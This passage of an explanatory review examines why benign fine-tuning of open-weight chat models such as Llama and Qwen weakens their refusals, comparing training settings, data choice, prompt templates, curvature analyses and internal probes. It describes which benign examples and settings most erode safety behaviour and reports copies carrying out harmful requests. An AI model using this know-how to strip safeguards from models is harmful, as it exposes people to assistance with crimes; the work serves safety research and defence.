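The first row has the most striking figure, but it is not the best evidence because MMLU accuracy also fell in that run, from 68.6% to 55.0%. The hundred everyday instructions used for training contain nothing that contradicts exam knowledge, so a loss of nearly 14 points in 25 updates suggests harsh training settings, probably a learning rate too high for full fine-tuning. A firm that ran any general test on the fine-tuned model would reject it.

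Two other rows are better evidence for this view. Llama, fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 examples, lost only three points on MMLU but carried out 45% of the harmful requests. Qwen, with full fine-tuning on 100 examples, lost less than one point on BoolQ and under five on MMLU but carried out 64%. Both models would pass a casual check, even though in these two runs they clearly lost refusal before general knowledge.

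It did not do so everywhere. Qwen with LoRA on 5,000 examples kept its refusals at least as well as its knowledge. And in Llama after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the order reversed: MMLU accuracy sank to 28%, barely above guessing, while the copy refused slightly more than it had after 100. "Lost first" therefore doesn't mean "lost most". A copy this damaged may also carry out fewer harmful requests because it answers everything badly, which is how Qi and colleagues explained why extra epochs on Alpaca didn't always raise their rates. (Or it may know more than 28% suggests, and have lost the knack of picking a lettered option.)

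LoRA's good result at 100 examples also calls for caution, because that run made only about 20 updates, at a batch size of 32, starting from a correction of zero. The three knowledge tests measure old abilities, so they don't show whether the copy learned much from Alpaca. LoRA doesn't always preserve safety behaviour. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that one epoch of LoRA training on Dolly at a high learning rate substantially raised harmfulness (on a scale from 0 to 1), to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to 0.20 and 0.22 in Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights.

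### Extra safety training

Models given extra safety training still complied with most harmful requests after fine-tuning, so light training by the developer does not seem to fully explain why refusals are fragile. A perfect score before fine-tuning also evidently predicts very little about the score afterwards. Guo and colleagues made two further versions of each shared model, one with 256 extra safety examples and one with about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Both versions of both models complied with none of the 330 requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the 256-example versions complied with 85.7% (Llama) and 72.4% (Qwen), more than the copies of the models as released. The 10,000-example versions complied with 59.6% and 67.5%. A Llama version trained on preferences between answers, using direct preference optimisation, went from 0% to 67.0%.

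Guo and colleagues also could not attribute the loss to a few unlucky training examples. Other researchers had blamed the minority of benign examples whose gradients conflict with refusal. But when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the three Llama versions on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least, according to two published rankings, harmful compliance still reached 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Choosing the least conflicting examples lowered compliance in five of the six comparisons but did not come close to preventing the loss of safety behaviour.

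The choice of test matters more than the second view implies. On StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, Llama as released resisted 44.8% of requests, the 10,000-example version resisted 90.5%, and that version after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples resisted 47.0%. By this measure, fine-tuning removed nearly all the resistance added by the extra safety training but none of what the released model already had. On the 330 requests, however, the same fine-tuning left the copy complying almost ten times as often as the released model. A firm would therefore conclude that its copy was no less safe than the model it had downloaded if it tested on StrongReject, but less safe if it tested on the 330 requests.

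### Late training on little data

One explanation has nothing to do with safety as such. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a language model as a compressor of its training data, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it briefly. They consider a large dataset D₁, such as the pretraining text, a much smaller one D₂, such as the safety examples, and a little new data D₃. As D₃ grows, the model's fit to both older datasets worsens, and they prove that

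(rate of loss on D₂) ≈ (|D₁| / |D₂|) × (rate of loss on D₁),

up to a constant factor. They compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times the size of the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens thousands of times as fast.

The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together and that their contents follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution. A user's copy trains only on the new data, so the result is at best an analogy for fine-tuning. In a more direct test, Ji and colleagues saved three successive stages of a model during its first training on instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, then trained each stage on outputs from another. Moving back toward an earlier stage gave a lower loss than moving forward in all 27 comparisons, though several gaps were tiny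 (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one). They also tested how quickly safety training wears off, but they used unsafe data, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when a firm fine-tunes on boiler enquiries. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea to single examples, and argues that the ones the shared model predicts worst push it most strongly back toward its earlier state.

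If this account is right, any behaviour a model learned late and from little data should be as fragile as refusal. MMLU can't test this, because the exam knowledge it measures comes mostly from pretraining. For a fairer comparison, Guo and colleagues trained models on science questions (SciQ) or on facts from news articles (MUSE-News), then fine-tuned them on 100 Alpaca examples.

| Ability and model | As released | After training on it | After 100 Alpaca examples |
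|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, Llama | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| SciQ, Qwen | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| MUSE-News, Llama | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| MUSE-News, Qwen | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

All the losses are much smaller than the losses of refusal, but only in the last row did the models first learn anything substantial that they could lose. Training Llama on SciQ made it slightly worse at SciQ, so what it lost later was something it already knew before that training. Qwen gained 7.3 points on the news facts and then lost 1.5, about a fifth of the gain. Qwen's extra safety training had removed its last 7 points of harmful compliance, and training on the same 100 Alpaca examples then added about 70. That row suggests that refusal is more fragile than other late learning, but a single row is weak support for a general claim.

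### The first few words

Refusals may differ from other behaviour learned late in training because they are so similar to one another. In a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also gave harmful answers to safety-trained models and to the pretrained models they were built from, and measured the KL divergence between each pair's predictions at every token. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, which showed that safety training had mostly changed how an answer begins.

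*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a reason why safety training acts mainly on the opening of an answer. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, a pretrained model will already continue it as one, so the later tokens produce almost no gradient.

This would explain much of why safety behaviour is lost first. Knowledge of chemistry and knowledge of law presumably depend on different weights, so a small change to the weights makes a model miss only a few exam questions. But if nearly every refusal begins with the same two or three words, a single change that makes those words less likely affects all 330 requests. Alpaca's answers have this effect because nearly all of them begin by helping, and so do the heating firm's 300 replies. However, the math answers that barely affected Llama-2 also begin by helping, so the opening words can't be the whole cause.

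### Curvature in the last layers

Guo and colleagues give a more specific account using the Fisher information matrix. They estimated the matrix separately for each block of weights, once from harmful requests paired with refusals and once from SciQ science questions paired with correct answers. In the released model, the steepest direction in each block accounted for 49% of the total curvature across the 64 steepest directions for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 72% and 22%. Extra safety training then lowered the curvature in the steepest direction for refusals about a hundredfold across most layers.

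Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples flattened the middle layers further. In the last layer, however, it made the output matrix of the layer's main computation 11.2 times as steep for refusals, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a narrow late pathway that routes a recognised harmful request to a refusal, and that benign training makes this pathway steep and easily disrupted. Springer and colleagues also reason from curvature, but how far their theorem applies depends on how well a local approximation describes real training.

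Part of the pattern may have arisen because this estimate uses fixed refusals. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* also shows that an estimate of this kind shrinks toward zero as a model learns to predict its fixed answers, even where the true curvature does not. Suppose a model makes a single choice between refusing, with probability p, and complying. The estimate is then proportional to (1 − p)², and the true Fisher information to p(1 − p). If safety training raises p from 0.9 to 0.99, the estimate falls by a factor of 100 but the true value only by a factor of 9. If fine-tuning then lowers p to 0.967, the estimate rises about elevenfold and the true value about threefold. The "flattening" and "re-sharpening" could therefore largely reflect changes in how probable refusals are.

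A change in p alone can't fully explain this result, because it would scale every layer together, and here the middle layers moved one way and the last layer the other. The concentration in one direction may also arise because refusals resemble one another far more than answers to science questions do. Their gradients will therefore tend to align whether or not safety has a separate pathway.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that affect only safety and found none. In five Llama and Qwen models, they extracted the main directions of the change in weights between the pretrained and safety-trained versions. Updates confined to these directions improved the models' mathematics more than equally large updates in random directions, but they also affected safety more. Guo and colleagues cite this paper among those that place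 safety in a few directions, although Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with everything else the model learns. Both results can hold, because refusals may be highly sensitive to a direction that other abilities also use. A developer who blocked all movement along that direction would then protect refusals, but the model would learn the user's task somewhat less well.

If steepness causes the loss of safety behaviour, training that favours flat regions should prevent it. Guo and colleagues tried this with an optimiser called ASAM, which lowers the training loss both at the current weights and in a small neighbourhood around them. After 100 examples, ASAM reduced Qwen's harmful compliance rate from 63.6% to 32.7%, but Llama's only from 75.4% to 63.3%. At 5,000 examples, Qwen did no better with ASAM than without it. These results modestly support the steepness explanation,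 but ASAM also preserved more of the MMLU score at 100 examples, so its benefit wasn't specific to safety.

### What swapping internal states can show

Guo and colleagues then examined the internal states of the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples and its fine-tuned copy. At each layer, they took the state at the point where the answer begins and converted it into scores for possible next words. They subtracted the highest score of any compliance word from the highest score of any refusal word, and called the difference the margin. In the fine-tuned copy, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

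To find the cause they used activation patching, which means running one model while overwriting part of its internal state with the state another model had at the same point. The effect of a patch is

(margin after the patch − copy's margin) ÷ (safe model's margin − copy's margin),

so 100% means that the copy is as inclined to begin with a refusal as the safe model was. Patches in later layers had larger effects, and the one after the final layer restored 96.9% of the margin. Guo and colleagues take this as showing that the last layer causes the loss of refusal.

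The 96.9% mainly confirms that fine-tuning hardly changed the output step. After the final layer, the model only rescales its state and applies one output matrix to get the scores for the next word. If that step were identical in the two models, copying the state across would restore exactly 100% of the margin, whichever layers fine-tuning had altered. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that a state taken from a late layer already includes the effects of every earlier layer. *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise notes that swaps between two models show where information takes effect, not which weights it comes from.

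How the effect grows with depth is more informative. If a patch just before the last layer restored little refusal, the copy's own last layer would have to be turning a refusing state into a complying one, perhaps with help from the unpatched states of the request itself. Guo and colleagues describe the effect as becoming dominant only at the final layer, which is some evidence for a late cause.

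### Recovery with ten examples

Whatever the cause of the damage, Guo and colleagues found that repairing it took few examples. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% in both model families after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. General scores mostly held steady or rose a little after the repair, but BoolQ fell by 11 points in Llama and 13 in Qwen when they repaired the versions fully fine-tuned on 10,000 examples.

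The evidence is less conclusive about what the copy had retained. Ten examples seem too few to teach a model which requests are harmful, so the copy presumably still had that knowledge. But they might be enough to teach it to refuse nearly everything. The three knowledge tests wouldn't reveal this, because the testing software only compares the probabilities of fixed options, and the model never writes a reply. Testing the copy on ordinary customer questions would show whether it refuses them.

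Guo and colleagues also restored refusals without any training, by starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut the harmful compliance rate from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama version fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version fine-tuned on 256. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge of safety, so the knowledge must have survived. Experiments by Qi and colleagues in 2024 weaken this argument. They used Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model with no safety training, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% when each answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model learns in pretraining that an apology usually precedes a refusal. Frozen probes provide better evidence that the knowledge survives. These simple classifiers, fitted to the shared model's internal states, still separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138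 benign copies that Cao and colleagues tested.

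## View 3: the loss depends on the data and the training settings

Guo and colleagues found that Llama lost most of its refusals after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, but none after LoRA fine-tuning on the same examples. People who hold the third view put more weight on this difference than on either result alone. They argue that safety loss depends on the choice of data and training settings, and that good choices can prevent most of it.

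A gentle training procedure may preserve refusals only because the copy learns less from it. A copy with no training at all keeps every refusal, but it hasn't learned the task the heating firm needs. A comparison of settings therefore supports the third view only if the safer copy learned the task about as well as the others.

### Learning rate, batch size and averaging

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, blame much of the reported loss of safety on poor optimisation. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca, by default at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ with 16 examples per update. They then tried rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, batches of up to 256 examples, and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before each update. They measured safety with AdvBench, a set of 520 direct harmful requests, and task performance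 with MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4o marked out of ten.

| Training | Dolly: MT-Bench | Dolly: harmful compliance | Alpaca: MT-Bench | Alpaca: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 4.46 | 16.0% | 4.98 | 18.5% |
| Best settings found | 4.89 | 4.6% | 4.67 | 8.1% |
| Weight averaging | 4.33 | 2.7% | 5.38 | 3.1% |

These rates come from a keyword test that counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase on a list, which includes "I cannot", "illegal" and "Hello!". A burglary plan that opens by warning that burglary is illegal would therefore count as safe. But the harm scores that GPT-4o gave the Dolly copies fell in the same order, from 1.59 to 1.34 and 1.02 on a scale where 1 is harmless, so the result isn't due to the keyword list.

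The effect of batch size is hard to separate from that of the amount of training, because larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch. Dolly has about 14,400 examples, so an epoch makes 900 updates in batches of 16 but only 56 in batches of 256. Kim and colleagues added epochs to compensate, but even five epochs at 256 make only about 280 updates. Gradient accumulation has the same effect as a larger batch. A large batch is not enough to preserve refusals, since Llama-2 lost them in Qi and colleagues' 2023 run on Alpaca with batches of 128. The evidence that learning rate matters is stronger. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, harmful compliance stayed high however many epochs Kim and colleagues ran, whereas at 2 × 10⁻⁵ it fell from 15.6% to 8.6%, with similar or better MT-Bench scores.

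Averaging gave the lowest rates. Alongside the weights θₜ after update t, the software keeps a running average that starts at the shared model:

θ̄ₜ = βθ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ.

With β = 0.25, Kim and colleagues got the 2.7% in the table. With β = 0.4 the rate was zero, but MT-Bench dropped to 3.29. They explain the benefit as the first view does, by saying that the average keeps the copy near the shared model. The formula doesn't support this. After ten updates at β = 0.25, the shared model's share of the average is 0.25¹⁰, about one part in a million, and the rest comes almost entirely from the last few updates. If training instead continues from the average each time, every step is a quarter shorter, which amounts to a slightly lower learning rate. The measured benefit may be real, but its cause is unclear. Their explanation fits a separate test better. When they mixed the original weights back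 into a finished copy, harmful compliance fell and MT-Bench stayed fairly steady.

The gains held for two other small models on AdvBench. Default training on Dolly left Qwen2.5-3B at 63.5% and Phi-3 at 49.0%. Better settings lowered these figures to 13.3% and 18.3%, and averaging lowered them to 3.1% and 1.5%. Llama-2 improved much less on WildJailbreak, whose requests try to get round a model's refusals. Its figure fell from 57.5% to 48.9% with better settings and to 37.3% with averaging. Better settings also lowered scores on complicated but harmless requests, from 80.5% to 74.8% for the Llama copy and from 88.6% to 80.0% for the Qwen copy, a drop that doesn't appear in MT-Bench scores. Averaging avoided nearly all of this drop in both copies.

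MT-Bench also can't show whether a copy learned to answer as Dolly does. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that training Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca did not improve its ability to follow instructions at all, so a copy that learned nothing might score just as well. Kim and colleagues show that a user can train on these datasets and lose much less safety, but not how much the safer copies learned.

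### Open-ended instructions and fixed answers

In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on seven tasks with right answers, which make learning easier to check. The tasks included true-or-false questions, sentence completion and school mathematics, with roughly 5,000 to 100,000 examples each. In their ordinary format, none of the tasks raised harmful compliance on AdvBench above the original model's 0%. On a second set of harmful questions, the original model complied 19% of the time, and every fine-tuned copy complied less often. The copies also learned, with accuracy on the GSM8K math problems rising from 19.1% to 30.0%. The result was similar for GPT-3.5 on one task, answering questions about everyday physical common sense. Its accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.9%, and its harmful compliance was 0.2%.

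Eiras and colleagues contrast their 0% with the losses that Qi and colleagues reported for Alpaca and Dolly. Qi and colleagues used a different set of requests, so a fairer comparison is the 16.0% that Kim and colleagues measured for Dolly on AdvBench, which is still well above 0%.

Part of that gap may come from the test, because training on a fixed-answer task can weaken refusal without any sign of it on AdvBench. Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K for six epochs, with three seeds, and accuracy rose from 20.3% to 33.4%. The fine-tuned models complied with only 0.3% of AdvBench requests. On DirectHarm4, which has 400 requests in four categories that fine-tuned models tend to answer, compliance rose from 2.8% to 11.0%.

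Some fine-tuned models may also look safe because they no longer answer in sentences. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that models trained to answer with a letter or a single word often answered harmful requests the same way. Replying "C" to a question about burglary gives no help with the crime, but it isn't really a refusal.

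The broadest comparison, by Cao and colleagues, still found less risk from task-style data with fixed answers. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its LoRA runs across seven chat models, and Dolly did so in 18, with a median rise in compliance of 22 points for each. Task-style data left compliance within a few points of where it started, except that GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial safety losses after LoRA training on GSM8K in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fixed answers lower the risk, but a firm can't assume its own combination of model and task is safe.

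Open-ended datasets also differ in how much damage they do. Kim and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a collection of instructions with detailed answers, and measured 0% on AdvBench, with a better MT-Bench score than Dolly gave. AdvBench may again be too easy a test. When Lyu and colleagues trained on OpenOrca, a related public dataset, the rate rose only from 0.2% to 2.1% on AdvBench, but from 2.8% to 36.3% on DirectHarm4 (in a single run).

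*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes an experiment that separates the effect of the answers' content from the effect of training itself. Models were trained on the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, once with the answers in those datasets and once with their own. Training on their own answers reduced safety far less, and with Dolly's questions safety improved after one epoch. So LoRA updates don't erase refusals by themselves, and most of the loss comes from new content. The objection applies most strongly here, because a model trained on its own answers has almost nothing to learn. The heating firm has the riskier kind of data, because it wants its copy of the model to write differently and its 300 replies are open-ended.

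### Some examples do more damage than others

A developer might be able to reduce the loss before any user starts training. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model loses its refusals faster when the fine-tuning data resemble the examples used in safety training. Since developers rarely publish those examples, Hsiung and colleagues built their own chat models from the pretrained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They trained each one on 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples that were similar to the fine-tuning data, dissimilar to them, or chosen at random. The fine-tuning data were either Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of dialogues to summarise.

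The models with dissimilar safety data ended up safest in all eight comparisons, beating those with similar data by 3 to 10 points. The largest gap was for the 13-billion-weight model with 5,000 safety examples. After training on SAMSum, 80.3% of its answers were harmful with similar safety data and 70.0% with dissimilar data. Summary quality was close, at 54.5 and 52.2 out of 100. But the versions of that model with dissimilar data were already about six points safer before fine-tuning, on average across tasks, which could account for more than half of the gap. In three of the four Alpaca comparisons, random safety data did worse than similar data, which similarity alone can't explain.

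A difference of a few points may also be due to chance. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three seeds, and harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Kim and colleagues compared whole datasets and found the reverse pattern. ORCA was the most similar to a public safety dataset and did the least harm, though all the similarities were close to zero. In Hsiung and colleagues' own results, the amount of safety data mattered more. With all 7,774 safety examples, the larger model's figure after fine-tuning on SAMSum was 53.3%, well below either of the other two.

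Differences between individual examples have much larger effects. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* scores each benign example by how much it is likely to weaken refusal. It then divides Dolly into five groups of 1,000 examples by score and trains a separate copy of the model on each group with the same settings.

| Model | Highest-risk 1,000 | Middle 1,000 | Lowest-risk 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
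| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 10.2% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.8% | 37.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.3% | 5.5% | 0.4% |

The table gives the rate of harmful compliance after training. All the training examples look harmless, and every cell used the same number of updates, so neither openly harmful examples nor the amount of training can explain the differences. Scores computed with Qwen3-8B also put the groups in the right order for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights, though the differences were smaller. In the largest model, harmful compliance ranged from 28.9% to 2.0%.

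Guo and colleagues had less success with the examples least in conflict with refusal, but they used full fine-tuning and earlier rankings. The rankings may partly explain the result. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, five other scoring methods put the groups in the right order in only two of 30 comparisons. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose filtering out the riskiest examples before training, and report that open-ended questions with long answers are more likely to be among these.

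Filtering is open to the same objection as a low learning rate. The model may have learned least from the safest thousand examples, and the table wouldn't show this because it compares the groups only by harmful compliance. For the heating firm, a filter might remove the replies that best show how its staff write.

### The format of the prompt

A chat application wraps each user's message in a template, which is fixed text that marks where the message begins. The template may also include instructions, such as a safety prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers usually train and deploy a model with the same template. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned models from 2023 on GSM8K to test whether developers should do this.

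| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Math accuracy | Harmful compliance (DirectHarm4) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, plain template | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| Trained and deployed with the plain template | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Trained and deployed with the safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Trained plain, deployed with the safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Training with the safety prompt did more harm than training without it. Perhaps the prompt became less effective because the model learned, over thousands of training examples, to answer helpfully when the prompt was present. If the prompt is added only after training, its old association with refusal may survive. Lyu and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism.

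The mixed procedure, which used plain training and added the safety prompt at deployment, kept about three-quarters of the gain in math accuracy that plain training gave. Stopping training early, with one template for both training and deployment, led to more harmful compliance at similar accuracy. The mixed procedure reduced accuracy less for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which reached 72.4% accuracy and 4.5% harmful compliance, compared with 73.1% and 27.0% when the safety prompt was used at both stages. Mistral-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

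Lyu and colleagues also wrote 100 requests that begin as a math problem and end by asking for something harmful. Llama-2 complied with 38% of them when the safety prompt was used in both training and deployment, and with 5% under the mixed procedure. But this protection depends on the template used in deployment, and anyone who can download the fine-tuned model can run it without a template.

### Delay or prevention

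If careful settings only delay the loss, safety should keep falling as a fine-tuned model gets better at its task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested this most directly. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on four tasks with checkable answers, using LoRA for five epochs. For each model and task, they picked the settings and epoch with the highest accuracy, as a user would. They used a safety classifier to judge these models' answers to 1,840 harmful requests.

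Harmful answers generally became more common over the first two epochs and then less common, while accuracy kept rising. The most accurate Llama-3.1-8B copy on science questions went from 48.1% to 74.1% accuracy, and its share of harmful answers fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. The two Qwen models trained on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, appeared to do worst, but the classifier often mistook their one-letter replies for unsafe answers. In the other 14 cases, the share of harmful answers rose nine times, always by less than eight percentage points, and fell five times. For these tasks, a copy can learn well without losing much safety. Alpaca has no such measure of accuracy, so these results don't show whether the same is true for open-ended data.

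In one run from *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, a low learning rate delayed the loss of safety but did not prevent it. Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned with LoRA for ten epochs on 5,000 Dolly examples at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Its safety score, on which higher is safer, fell from about 5 to 4 while the weights covered most of the distance they would move in a harmful direction. The score then fell below 1, although the weights were moving more slowly. With Alpaca, the final score depended on the amount of data and was 3.8 for 3,000 examples and −0.3 for 50,000. A delay may be enough for a user with a few hundred examples, because training can end before the steep drop begins.

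Some conflict between safety and capability may remain under any training settings. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive theoretical limits on how much capability a copy can gain while staying safe, for two kinds of fine-tuning designed to preserve safety. The limits depend partly on how similar the datasets are and on the shape of the safety loss around the shared model. They are compatible with the third view, since an unavoidable trade-off can still be far smaller for one dataset than for another.

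| Factor | Size of effect on harmful compliance | Models tested | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and batch size | From 16–63% down to 5–18% on AdvBench | Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3 | Moderate: general scores similar, learning of the new data unmeasured |
| Weight averaging | Down to 2–3% on AdvBench | The same three | Moderate for the effect, weak for the explanation |
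| Open-ended or fixed-answer data | Median rise of 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly; usually a few points for fixed answers | Seven chat models, plus smaller studies | Strong, with exceptions for GSM8K |
| Similarity to the safety data | 3 to 10 points | Purpose-built Llama-2 models, 7B and 13B | Weak: gaps within the range of seed differences |
| Choice of benign examples | From 45–80% down to 0–5% on Dolly | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B | Strong for safety; learning not compared |
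| Safety prompt only at deployment | From 18% to 1% (Llama-2), 27% to 4.5% (GPT-3.5) | Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral-7B | Fairly strong: accuracy nearly matched, but all models from 2023 |
| Settings chosen for task accuracy | Between a fall and a rise of eight points, leaving out misjudged one-letter answers | Four Llama and Qwen models, 1B to 8B | Moderate: fixed-answer tasks and LoRA only |

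## View 4: the model still recognises harm but refuses less

If the heating firm's copy carries out 40% of harmful test requests, fine-tuning may have blurred the difference between a question about burglary and a question about boilers. Or the copy may still separate the two as sharply as the shared model did, and help with the burglary anyway. A refusal test gives the same result in both cases, but the repairs would differ. The copy would have to relearn which requests are harmful in the first case, but only relearn to refuse requests it still recognises as harmful in the second.

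The fourth view is that benign fine-tuning preserves the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests but weakens its effect on the answer. "Recognises" here means only that the two kinds of request produce different internal states, which a simple classifier can tell apart. There is strong evidence that these states stay different, but much less evidence that the fine-tuned model uses the difference.

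### Frozen probes

Each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, the hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that turns one of these lists, h, into a score:

s = w·h + b.

Cao and colleagues chose w and b so that harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low. They fitted a separate probe for every layer of each shared model, using 432 requests of each kind, and kept another 288 of each for testing. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to fine-tuned copies to test whether the information that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests was still encoded as it was in the shared model. Fitting a new probe to each copy could only have shown that this information was present in some form.

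They read the hidden states at two points. At the last token of the request, the model has processed the whole question. The chat template then adds a few tokens that hand the turn to the assistant, and at the last of these the model computes the first token of its answer. At both points, they measured how far apart the two groups of scores lay:

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) ÷ spread,

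where the spread is the pooled standard deviation. Retention is the copy's d′ divided by the shared model's.

The experiment covered eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion weights. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Cao and colleagues trained 120 copies with LoRA and another 18 by full fine-tuning. Each LoRA copy was trained on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, Dolly, Code-Alpaca (programming instructions), GSM8K or MedQA (medical exam questions), with three seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. In 84 of the 138 copies, harmful compliance rose by at least ten points, their threshold for weakened refusal.

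### What the probes showed

Measured at the end of the request, the separation between harmful and harmless requests survived in all 138 copies, with retention between 97% and 113%. In every copy, the probe scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.87% of the time. This included a copy of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Retention was no lower in copies that complied more. In the copies with weakened refusal, the hidden states had moved by a median of about half the distance between the average harmful and harmless states, but the separation along the probe's direction remained intact.

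At the last token before the answer, copies whose refusal had weakened retained a median of 38% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for copies whose refusal had held. The more compliance had risen, the less separation remained (rank correlation −0.87). Within each of the eight models, every copy with weakened refusal retained less separation than every copy whose refusal had held. Only the harmful requests moved, shifting toward the harmless side.

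A probe can lose most of its separation and still rank requests well, as an invented example shows. In the example, the shared model's scores average 0 for harmless requests and 8 for harmful ones, with a spread of 1 and a threshold of 4. In the real copies with weakened refusal, the gap shrank to a median of 53% of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.3. Those changes would put the example's average harmful score at 4.24 and lower d′ from 8 to 3.26, or 41% of its original value. If the scores follow normal distributions, a random harmful request would still outscore a random harmless one 99% of the time, but 43% of harmful requests would fall below the old threshold. Similarly, the real probes ranked such pairs correctly at least 98.1% of the time in every copy, but missed a median of 39% of harmful requests where refusal had weakened.

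Cao and colleagues scaled each score so that 0 is the shared model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. Just before the answer, the bank-robbery request scored 1.02 in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which declined. It scored 0.52 in the copy trained on Alpaca, which began to list the steps of a robbery, and 1.01 in the copy trained on GSM8K, which declined. At the end of the request, the probe still classified it as harmful in both copies.

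The score doesn't reliably predict whether the model will refuse. In the same Alpaca copy, the score for a request for tools that collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the copy complied. The score for a request about stealing personal information stayed near 1, and the copy refused. But a third request's score fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the copy still declined, with a warning in place of its stock refusal. Across the copies with weakened refusal, the median score was 0.39 for requests they carried out and 0.62 for requests they refused. The shared model's scores hardly predicted which requests the copies would carry out, so these were not simply borderline cases from the start.

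The internal change also came before most of the change in behaviour. In the LoRA runs Cao and colleagues followed that ended with weakened refusal, median retention before the answer had dropped to 50% after 25 of 200 updates, close to its final 45%. Harmful compliance had by then made less than half of its eventual rise. This lag is expected when models always give their most probable answer.

### What a probe can't show

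Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement with other probes and other requests. The table gives median retention.

| Probe or test | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | Before answer, refusal weakened | Before answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 103% | 101% | 38% | 87% |
| Probe refitted to each copy | 103% | 102% | 67% | 95% |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 102% | 101% | 51% | 90% |
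| Requests matched in length | 102% | 101% | 41% | 87% |
| Requests from other sources | 84% | 94% | 46% | 89% |
| Control: is the request long? | 99% | 99% | 58% | 72% |

The refitted probe recovers a good part of the separation lost at the token before the answer, so fine-tuning rearranged some of the information about harm rather than destroying it. The control probe, which detects whether a request is longer than usual and has nothing to do with harm, also loses separation there, so fine-tuning disturbs this token in general. But the harm probe loses much more separation than the control where refusal weakened, and less than the control where refusal held.

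The row for other sources weakens the claim that separation at the request is fully intact. The original harmful requests came from two safety tests and the harmless ones from Alpaca and Dolly, so a probe could partly tell them apart by style. On harmful requests from other collections, the probe at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% at its original threshold, even in the shared models. In the copies with weakened refusal, it kept 84% of its separation on these requests, still far more than the 46% kept just before the answer.

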